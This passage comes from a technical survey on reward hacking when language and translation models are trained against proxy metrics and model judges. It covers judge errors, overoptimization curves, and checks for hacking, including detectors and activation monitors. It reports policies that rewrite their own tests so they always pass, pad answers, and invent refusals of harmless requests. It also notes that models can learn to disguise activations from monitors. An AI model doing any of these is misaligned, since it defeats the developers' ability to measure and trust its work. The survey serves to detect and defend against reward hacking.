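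Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a response that met only part of the criterion, such as one that named a drug but not its dose when the criterion asked for both. In 35%, it treated something unstated as stated, such as a dose it inferred from the context. In 29%, it accepted something on the same topic but not what the criterion asked for, such as a related drug. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy produced more of the vague, partly complete answers that judges already tended to pass, and didn't need to find new ways to mislead them.

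*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar gap between the training score and an independent judge's score, which widened from 29% to as much as 44% on the hard part of HealthBench. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak. The paper argues that this indicates hacking, because a judge that was merely stricter would lower the whole curve by the same amount without making it turn downwards. It acknowledges that the independent judge's errors might also change as the policy changes. The invented refusals are an example, though in that case the errors favoured the policy and hid the hacking.

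### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, using a strong judge removed most of the wrongly awarded credit, but the responses still got worse in other respects. When the panel had the rubrics, it preferred the responses of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those of the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4%.

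Without the rubrics, the panel also rated five qualities on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The responses had become much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The rubrics may explain why. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should mention, but they can't list every false statement a bad answer might add. An extra paragraph could therefore earn credit for whatever it happened to mention and seldom lowered the score. During training, the share of content-rewarding criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while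 the share they met of the criteria that check for errors or unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Using a stronger judge reduced the damage. On science questions, overall quality fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. But the panel preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on only 37.6% of science prompts.

These ratings come from a panel of models, which could have its own biases, for instance against long answers. On individual criteria, the panel's members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but that check doesn't cover the overall comparisons made without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting and did not test whether giving more weight to errors would have kept the responses accurate and short.

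## How to check whether a higher score is a real gain

To show that a higher training score means better outputs, a developer needs evidence that was not used in training. The developer can collect it in six steps: choose several other metrics, plot all the scores during training, count simple properties of the outputs, score the outputs against the wrong references, read the most suspicious outputs, and ask people to compare the trained model's outputs with the starting model's without knowing which is which.

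### Step 1: choose a panel of metrics before training

The panel consists of metrics that training does not use. The developer should choose them in advance, because afterwards it is tempting to report only the ones that went up. For a translation model trained on COMET, the panel might contain the character-overlap metric chrF, a learned metric built on a different pretrained network, and a model judge from another company. A panel catches exploits that work on only one metric, such as the hotel review that BLEURT scored highly, but it misses any flaw that its metrics share with the training metric.

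Such shared flaws can be common. Gehrmann asked several language models whether a summary was supported by its source article, using 7,793 summaries that people had already judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The models he tested matched the human labels on 70% to 74% of the summaries. If their mistakes were independent, two models with that accuracy would agree only about 60% of the time. Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the human labels, but when two judges agree this often, the second adds little evidence.

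Metrics with different base models can also share a bias. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies metric interference, which occurs when developers use the same metric, or a related one, to both build and evaluate a system. In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter translation model sampled 20 candidates for each sentence. A metric then compared every candidate with the others, and the system kept the one with the best average score. This procedure, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, optimizes for the metric without changing the network. The table shows the results for English–Chinese.

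| How the system chose its output | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| Best candidate by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Best candidate by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

On this language pair, selecting outputs with either COMET or BLEURT raised that metric's score and the COMETKiwi score, but lowered the other metric's score and both word-overlap scores. On the other three pairs, the new outputs scored higher on all the learned metrics, so a developer who selected with COMET and checked with BLEURT would have seen what looked like confirmation. The two metrics start from different networks, but their scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75, which Pombal and colleagues attribute to similar training data and architectures.

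To separate real gains from interference, researchers compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, both decoding greedily. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of the sentences. When they used COMET to choose the smaller model's outputs, the two metrics agreed on only about 63%, and on about a third of the sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Once COMET has been used to pick the outputs, a conversion table from earlier research no longer holds, under which a rise of that size would mean that people prefer the new system 95% of the time.

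In the 2024 WMT translation competition, a system that used COMET to choose its translations ranked first on all 11 language pairs according to the automatic metrics, but not according to human judges.

Switching to another metric would not have corrected this. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric reproduced the human ranking of pairs that included this system, on a scale where 1 is perfect. COMET reached 0.828, the learned metrics xCOMET and MetricX reached 0.820 and 0.822, and chrF reached 0.596. So a metric used in decoding is no longer a fair measure of that system, but related metrics are no fairer, and word overlap is a poor replacement. A fall in word overlap can also be a false alarm, as it was when Shu and colleagues trained on BLEURT.

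Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which predicts a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. The predictor is trained only on translations from systems that never used COMET, and its prediction replaces the suspect system's COMET score. Accuracy over all pairs of systems barely changed (0.828 with and without the correction), while accuracy among the strongest systems rose slightly, from 0.678 to 0.685. A better choice of inputs raised accuracy over all pairs to 0.866.

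A developer can also use this idea as a warning signal during training, by fitting the prediction on the starting model's outputs and watching whether the trained score rises above what the panel predicts. Pombal and colleagues tested only decoding and the selection of training data, where the distortion was milder, and left training on a metric to later work.

### Step 2: plot the scores against the distance from the starting model

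At every checkpoint, the developer should record the training score, the panel and the distance between the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

To estimate the policy's divergence from the starting model, the developer samples outputs from the policy and averages the difference between their log-probabilities under the two models. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 2 nats means that the policy's outputs are typically about 7 ($e^2$) times as probable under the policy as under the starting model.

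The standard form of this plot comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. Then they optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

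The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, two simple formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first formula applies to choosing the best of $n$ samples, and the second to reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size and training data of the reward model. The second formula peaks where its derivative is zero, at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.5, the gold score would peak at a divergence of 7.4 nats and return to its starting value by 55 nats.

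Gao and colleagues also tested the best-of-$n$ formula on data they had not used to find it. The divergence of this method is known exactly:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula, chosen from results for up to 1,000 samples (5.9 nats), then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (10 nats).

A panel score that rises more slowly than the training score is not in itself a sign of hacking. Suppose the training score equals the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true gain is then a fixed fraction of the measured gain:

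$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, half of any measured gain is real, however far the optimisation goes. This kind of noise cannot make true quality fall, so if the panel score starts to fall while the training score still rises, the most likely explanation is that the policy now writes outputs unlike those on which the metric was reliable.

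Distance from the starting model is a poor measure of hacking on its own. If the starting model writes an exploit once in a thousand outputs, a policy that always writes it can be only $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, away. Reinforcement learning also moves the model much further than best-of-$n$ selection does for the same gain, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked more alike in a plot of the gold score against the training score, and developers should draw that plot as well.

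The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model may share errors with the smaller reward models. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), confirms the shape of the curve but has the same weakness, because it used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. It examined methods that train a policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

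Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. In their model, the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the divergence from the starting model, $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof treats each limit separately. A policy that stays within $K$ nats can shift only so much probability towards good responses, and $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ responses.

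Ten times as many comparisons therefore support only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It can't be used to choose a stopping point, because nobody can measure $p$ for a real task. The bound also doesn't describe how far quality falls once a policy has been optimised too far, and it doesn't apply to BLEU or ROUGE, which aren't trained on comparisons.

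For an actual run, the developer still has to find the turning point from the panel, and the panel must cover every checkpoint because hacking can disappear and return. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests that determined the score. In the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new ones. They then mostly attempted honest solutions until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that always passed. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds, and a check at step 20 alone would have found mostly honest attempts.

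### Step 3: count length, repetition, language and duplicates

Some exploits show up in simple counts, which need no references and almost no computation. The developer should compare each count with its value for the starting model on the same inputs.

Length is the first thing to check because many scores reward it. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. It helps to plot the whole distribution of lengths, since the average can hide a split between outputs that became very short and others that became very long. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but quality still fell with too much optimisation.

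To detect repetition, the developer can measure the share of three-word sequences that occur more than once in an output. Doing this separately for short and long inputs helps, because the repetition that Pang and colleagues found after training on BLEURT occurred mostly in very long sentences.

A language identifier catches translations in the wrong language and passages copied from the source. These errors matter most with quality estimation, because it doesn't compare the translation with a reference in the target language, which would lower the score.

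Duplicates are identical outputs that the policy gives for different inputs. Yan and colleagues' output entropy summarizes duplication in one number but misses partial matches, so the developer should also list the most common two- and three-word openings and endings, such as "with a" in captions.

None of these counts reveals an output of normal length, in the right language and in varied wording that gets the content wrong.

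### Step 4: score the outputs against the wrong reference

A good translation should score well against its own reference and badly against the reference for a different sentence. To test this, the developer pairs each output with the reference for another input, preferably one of similar length, and reruns the metric on the same outputs. With quality estimation, the developer swaps the source texts instead, and with a model judge, the developer swaps the prompts.

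Let $m$ be the average score against the right references and $s$ the average against the wrong ones, with subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after training. The gain then splits into two parts:

$$m_1 - m_0 = (s_1 - s_0) + \big[(m_1 - s_1) - (m_0 - s_0)\big].$$

The first part is the gain that the outputs would have made against any reference. Suppose training raises $m$ from 0.62 to 0.71 and $s$ from 0.20 to 0.27. Then 0.07 of the 0.09 gain does not depend on the input. Some of that 0.07 may still be legitimate, since a metric can give a more fluent sentence a slightly higher score regardless of the reference. But a large first part is a strong reason to look at the outputs.

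This test would catch the hotel review. It might also catch refusals that cite invented rules, since they would fit almost any prompt. It misses exploits added to a real attempt at the task. For example, when the metric compares a correct caption that has a meaningless ending with the wrong image's captions, its score drops as much as that of the same caption without that ending. The test also misses errors that leave most of the matching words in place, such as "rejected" instead of "approved".

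### Step 5: read the highest-scoring outputs

Reading a random sample is an inefficient way to find a rare exploit. If a fraction $f$ of the outputs contains the exploit, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ outputs is $1 - (1-f)^n$. For a 95% chance, a reader needs about 60 outputs when $f$ is 5% and about 300 when $f$ is 1%.

Exploits are concentrated among the outputs with the highest training scores, so the developer should read those first, then the outputs whose training score rose most while the panel score fell. In the experiments of Pombal and colleagues, such disagreements affected only about a third of the sentences but accounted for the drop in average chrF. The developer should compare each output with its input and the starting model's output, since many exploits look acceptable in isolation.

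The developer should read samples from the training run as well as the outputs the finished system would give, because an exploit appears in the samples well before it appears in greedily decoded outputs.

Reading outputs can catch exploits that nobody anticipated and that every metric on the panel scores too highly. But readers can only catch problems they recognise. Someone who doesn't know the target language cannot judge a translation, and someone without medical training will miss a wrong dose in a fluent answer. Readers also know which outputs to suspect, so it is hard for them to judge fairly whether the model has improved overall.

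### Step 6: run a blind human comparison

In a blind comparison, raters see an input with two outputs in random order, one from the starting model and one from the trained model. They choose the better output without knowing which model wrote it. Raters must see the input because otherwise they can only check the outputs against the reference, as a metric does.

The number of comparisons depends on the smallest difference that the developer wants to detect. If the models are equally good, the trained model should win 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate $p$, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equal, the developer needs about

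$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

comparisons. For $p = 0.55$, the numerator is $0.98 + 0.418 = 1.398$. Dividing by 0.05 gives 27.96, and the square of that is about 780.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Many published studies use far fewer than 780 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/100}$, or 5 percentage points. An observed win rate of 55% is only one standard error above 50%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%. If the true win rate is 55%, a study of this size has only about a 17% chance of finding a significant difference.

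These figures count only comparisons with a winner. In the caption study by Guo and colleagues, about 35% of judgements were ties, and at that rate it takes about 1,200 comparisons to get 780 with a winner. Asking several people about the same pair adds less information than asking about new pairs, because their answers are correlated. With $k$ raters per pair and a correlation $\rho$ between their answers, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho$. With three raters per pair and a correlation of 0.4, it takes about 1,400 judgements on 470 pairs to match one judgement on each of 780 pairs.

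The developer should also fix the number of comparisons in advance. Checking the result after every batch and stopping as soon as it is significant at the 5% level raises the false alarm rate well above 5%.

WMT still relies on people for its official results. In 2025 the organisers first released a ranking by automatic metrics and warned that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. The official evaluation used professional annotators (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For most language pairs, they marked the errors in each translation and gave it an overall score. For two pairs, they used a more detailed scheme that also classifies every error.

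A human comparison can still miss rare failures, because one disastrous output in 1,000 barely changes a win rate. People can also make the same mistakes as the proxy. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted. If the proxy learned from such choices, the policy may have learned to produce responses like these, and raters who make the same mistake will approve of them.

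### Language models as hacking detectors

Reading and human comparison are too slow to repeat at every checkpoint, so several groups have tried to detect hacking automatically. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets into one benchmark. The researchers gave six general-purpose language models 5,021 examples, each a task with a model's response, and asked for the probability that the response was a hack. The examples range from a recommendation letter padded with superlatives to programs that replace their own tests.

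The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that the detector gives a more than 50% probability of being a hack. MALT and TRACE are sets of long transcripts in which a model uses tools over many turns.

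| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had an AUROC of 0.960 and a false-positive rate of 9.4%, but Quan and colleagues could not test it on MALT.

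Even the lowest false-positive rate produces many false alarms when hacks are rare. Among 10,000 outputs with 100 hacks, a detector with a rate of 2.2% would flag about 218 honest outputs. Even if it also caught every hack, two thirds of the outputs it flagged would be honest. GPT-5 Nano would flag about 3,500 honest outputs. Such detectors are therefore better suited to choosing which outputs people should read, or to tracking the share of flagged outputs over time, than to deciding individual cases.

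The four strongest detectors in the table were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the long transcripts. Quan and colleagues cannot tell whether length, tool use or the type of hack causes the drop, because all three differ between the sources.

Training a detector on labelled examples did not make it reliable on new sources or formats. Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five of six sources and tested it on the remaining one, holding out each source in turn. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895. On one source it rose from 0.745 to 0.984, but on School of Reward Hacks it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Performance fell further when the format changed. A detector trained on open-ended responses scored 0.997 on new examples of the same format but only 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, which is below chance and below the untrained model's 0.587.

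School of Reward Hacks is the source closest to training on a metric, since its tasks include gaming a simple measure such as the number of positive words. But its prompts state the measure, so the detector's input includes what the response might be exploiting. An ordinary translation prompt doesn't mention COMET, so good results on this benchmark don't show that a detector would recognise a translation written to score well on a learned metric.

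### Reconstructing what the policy learned to value

Another approach compares the trained policy with the starting model and works out what training rewarded. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a known result about training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best policy for a reward $R$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

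where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so the responses that training made much more probable are the ones it rewarded most. A developer who has both models can compute this ratio and read the outputs where it is highest.

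Beigi and colleagues assume that an auditor can only sample from the starting model and the trained model. They train a new network to pick out the one response from the trained model in a set where the other four are from the starting model. They use the network's scores as the reconstructed reward. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89.

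They then split the reconstructed reward into separate contributions using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They count a feature as suspicious if it raises the reward and its average contribution on known hacks is more than two standard deviations above normal. The detection score is the combined contribution of the suspicious features. The table compares its AUROC with that of the training reward and of a simple rule for each kind of hack, such as response length.

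| Kind of hack | Training reward | Simple rule | Reconstructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a synthetic reward model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Needlessly long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Counting words detected long-windedness fairly well, which supports the simple counts in step 3, but the simple rules were weak at detecting the other two kinds of gaming. The reconstructed reward did better on all three. The results do not include a false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many legitimate outputs a usable threshold would flag.

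The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled hacks of the kind it is meant to find, so it is poorly suited to finding unknown exploits. Its advantage is that the features have readable descriptions. For the long answers, 22 suspicious features fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. A developer can use these descriptions to learn what the score rewarded, as well as which outputs to distrust.

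### Reading the model's internal activations

A policy's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text, can also separate hacks from honest outputs. Wu and Tang looked for this in the experiment where models could overwrite their own tests. They wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. For 60 of the pairs, they subtracted the average activation of the honest sentences from that of the shortcut sentences. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space, and an output gets a higher shortcut score the further its activations lie along that direction.

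None of the sentences were about programming, but the shortcut score still separated hacked programs from legitimate ones with an AUROC of 0.97. Directions for unrelated properties, such as formality and code style, reached only 0.51 to 0.57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked the hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did. Training barely changed the shortcut direction, so a developer could compute it once, before training, and apply it at every checkpoint.

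The result comes from two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and one blatant hack, rewriting tests. A policy that drifts towards phrases a metric overrates may not represent this as a shortcut, because its input contains no information about what the metric rewards.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, applied a similar method to a 27-billion-parameter model working on long programming tasks. They used 103 transcripts of up to 120 turns, 42 of which contained a successful hack. They found their direction by contrasting passages in which the model moves towards a hack with passages in which it explicitly declines one. Before a hack, the score along this direction seemed to jump briefly instead of staying high, so a monitor that averages over a long passage could miss the signal. Another language model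 labelled the passages, and its labels matched human ones with an F1 score of 0.784, where 1 is perfect.

Meek and colleagues use the direction only to monitor and steer the finished model. They warn against training on such a monitor because capable models can learn to disguise their activations. The same applies to every check on the panel. If a developer adds a detector's score to the reward, or repeatedly picks the checkpoint with the best detector score, that detector becomes part of the proxy, and the developer needs a new one for the final evaluation.

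## Does variance reduction narrow the gap?

A good baseline reduces the noise in the policy-gradient estimate without changing its average. It depends only on the proxy's scores, so it contains no information about the intended quality and can't be used to distinguish exploits from good outputs. Reducing noise can still affect whether and how soon an exploit emerges during training, and this indirect effect can help or hurt.

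### An example with three outputs

Suppose a policy can produce three outputs for some input. A is good, B is mediocre, and C is an exploit that gets the highest proxy score. The policy stores one number per output, called a logit, and computes the probabilities from the logits:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The gradient of the expected proxy score with respect to logit $z_i$ is

$$p_i\,(r_i - V), \qquad V = \sum_j p_j r_j.$$

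Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive this rule as a special case of a more general one. A constant baseline doesn't affect it, because subtracting $b$ from every score also lowers the mean $V$ by $b$.

The table applies the rule to a policy that starts with a mean proxy score of 0.564. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the update when it comes from a single sampled output.

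| Output | Proxy | Quality | Probability | Expected update | Noise, no baseline | Noise, baseline 0.564 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | +0.0216 | 0.269 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 | −0.0250 | 0.264 | 0.016 |
| C (exploit) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | +0.0034 | 0.089 | 0.033 |

The baseline cuts the noise in A's update by a factor of ten without changing the expected updates. Average quality starts at 0.736 and rises at first, because nearly all the probability that B loses goes to A. C has the highest advantage, but its logit grows slowly because the policy rarely produces it. A developer who looked at the run at this stage would see both the proxy and the quality improving.

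Suppose the probabilities later stand at 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The mean proxy score is now 0.622, above A's score of 0.6. The expected updates are −0.0198 for A, −0.0024 for B and +0.0222 for C. Quality had risen to 0.828, but it now falls as probability moves from A to C. If training continues long enough, C takes almost all the probability and quality approaches 0.1.

Since $V = 0.6 - 0.1\,p_B + 0.3\,p_C$, the logit of A, the good output, starts to fall when C's probability exceeds a third of B's. A therefore loses its advantage as training removes B, the mediocre output. Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change when this happens in the expected update.

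### Which errors in the proxy do harm

The mean score $V$, which most baselines try to estimate, also separates the outputs that gain probability from those that lose it. Shang and colleagues use this to identify which errors in a proxy matter. An error that lifts a bad output above $V$ is dangerous because training then makes that output more likely. If the output stays below $V$, the error is usually harmless, since training suppresses the output either way. In the example, the proxy could give B a score of 0.3 instead of 0.5 without harm.

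Shang and colleagues prove that errors on rare outputs have little effect over a limited amount of training, even with exact gradients, where every output contributes to every update. The outputs must be very rare, though. For outputs with features of length 1, a maximum reward error of 1 and one unit of training time, the result guarantees a final policy within 1% of the one that correct rewards would give only if the wrongly scored outputs have a combined starting probability below about one in a million. Doubling the training time lowers that threshold to about four in a hundred billion. An exploit that the policy writes once in a hundred outputs is far too common for the guarantee to apply.

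In their main theorem, Shang and colleagues prove that if an output with a middling reward is much more probable than the highest-reward output, the policy first concentrates on the middling one and can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. They treat this as an obstacle to reaching the highest-reward output, but when that output is an exploit of the proxy, the delay protects quality.

The three-output example can show how long the protection lasts. With B gone, C's probability $c$ grows at the rate

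$$\frac{dc}{dt} = 0.6\,c^2(1-c)^2,$$

where $t$ is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. C reaches a probability of 50% after 180 units of time if it starts at 1%, after about 1,700 if it starts at 0.1%, and after about 16,700 if it starts at 0.01%. A strong starting model that almost never writes the exploit could therefore train for a long time before quality fell, and a short run might end before then.

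This simple calculation gives each output its own logit. In a real network, outputs share parameters, so reinforcing one output also changes the probability of similar ones. The general rule by Shang and colleagues adds a term for each pair of outputs that depends on how similar their features are. An exploit that closely resembles good outputs, such as a correct caption with a meaningless ending, can therefore gain probability before the policy has produced it often.

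Shang and colleagues also tested whether this account of errors helps to choose a reward model. They trained four language models with RLOO on each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model to stand in for true quality. The standard measure of a reward model is how often it ranks a preferred response above the rejected ones. Their version doesn't penalise a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in quality better than the standard measure did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer can use the distinction to decide which high-scoring outputs to read, but it is too weak to certify a proxy.

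### What less noise changes

The most predictable effect of variance reduction is faster training, because a less noisy gradient estimate allows larger steps or reaches the same score with fewer samples. *ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives an example from mathematics, where the score was a check of the final answer. A critic predicts the expected score and how much each token raises or lowers it. The method subtracts both predictions from the actual score, then adds a correction that keeps the expected gradient unchanged.

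They compared it with Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and with REINFORCE without a baseline. The table shows average accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems.

| Policy size | REINFORCE | Dr. GRPO | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 29.5% | 47.4% | 53.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 62.3% | 67.1% | 68.8% |
| 4 billion | 75.5% | 80.3% | 78.5% |

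ABC matched Dr. GRPO's training score after about 50 updates, compared with about 6,000 for the full Dr. GRPO run. But each ABC update used 8,192 solutions, and the critic had already trained on 8.2 million solutions from other runs. The gains are real because checking the final answer is close to what the developer wants. With a flawed proxy, the same speed would make the policy find the exploit sooner.

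Noise also affects whether an exploit remains likely enough to be sampled and reinforced. In the three-output example, 100 samples have a 37% chance of containing no C. Without a baseline, every score is positive, so each sample of A widens the gap between the logits of A and C by 0.246 times the learning rate. With the baseline at 0.564, the gap widens by only 0.015 times the learning rate. A noisy run with large steps can therefore make C so improbable that it is never sampled. This prevents the exploit only by accident, since the same process can just as easily eliminate a rare output that is excellent.

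Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, has a different effect because it reweights prompts. Suppose one of eight outputs on a hard prompt passes the test, and only by exploiting it, while four of eight outputs on a medium prompt pass honestly. If training subtracts only the group mean, the exploit gets an advantage of 0.875 and each honest success gets 0.5. After the division, the values are 2.65 and 1, so the exploit's weight relative to an honest success rises from 1.75 to 2.65. This will do the most damage when the hard prompts are also the ones on which cheating is easier than solving the problem.

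Once the policy uses the exploit in every response to a prompt, all the scores in the group are equal, so training on that prompt stops and the score cannot move the policy away from the exploit.

PPO partly replaces the actual score with a critic's predictions, which, unlike subtracting a baseline, can bias the gradient. When Pan and colleagues updated the policy from the critic's token-by-token estimates alone, it did better than the unbiased version early in training but then fell behind. The critic had in effect become a second proxy with its own errors. Replacing the score in this way can move the policy away from the original proxy's optimum, but nothing directs it towards the intended quality.

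### When a baseline adds noise

Even the standard aim of a baseline, to match the expected score, doesn't always reduce noise. Pan and colleagues prove this with a policy that has two outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. If the policy produces the better output with probability $p$, the expected score is also $p$. The variance of the gradient estimate is

$$p(1-p)^3 \ \text{without a baseline}, \qquad p(1-p)(1-2p)^2 \ \text{with } b = p.$$

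The baseline increases the variance whenever $p$ is above 2/3. At $p = 0.9$, the estimate without a baseline is 0.1 after a success and 0 after a failure. With the baseline, it is 0.01 after a success and 0.81 after a failure. Both estimates average 0.09, but the baseline raises the standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.24.

A policy that has nearly mastered its score or nearly settled on an exploit is in the range where this happens. The example has only one parameter, so it proves that the problem can occur but gives little indication of its size in a large network. When Pan and colleagues measured the first update of three language models, a learned value baseline reduced the variance by about 30%.

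The shrinkage baseline of Zeng and colleagues, which mixes a prompt's own average with the average over other prompts, estimates the expected score more accurately. Its weight on the other prompts is

$$\lambda = \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{v}{v+s},$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts in the batch, $s$ is the variance of the expected score between prompts, and $v$ is the average variance within a prompt divided by $G-1$, for $G$ outputs per prompt.

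Suppose the variance is 0.15 within prompts and 0.10 between them. With 64 prompts and four outputs each, as in their mathematics experiments, $v$ is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 0.33. With 16 outputs per prompt, $\lambda$ drops to 0.09 because each prompt's own average is fairly reliable.

In the case with four outputs, mixing the averages lowers the baseline's mean squared error from 0.05 to about 0.034. The average squared advantage, a rough guide to the noise in the update, falls from 0.20 to 0.184. Even a baseline with no error would lower it only to 0.15, because outputs for the same prompt still have different scores.

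Zeng and colleagues' method improved on the leave-one-out baseline in mathematics, where the training score again comes from checking the answer. With a flawed metric, their method would better estimate the average of the flawed scores. If exploits make up a tenth of the samples, their inflated scores count towards the baseline like any others.

### Does the reward drive the gains at all?

In machine translation, researchers have disputed whether the reward matters. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English model using REINFORCE with a reward based on BLEU, and BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, BLEU rose to 30.72.

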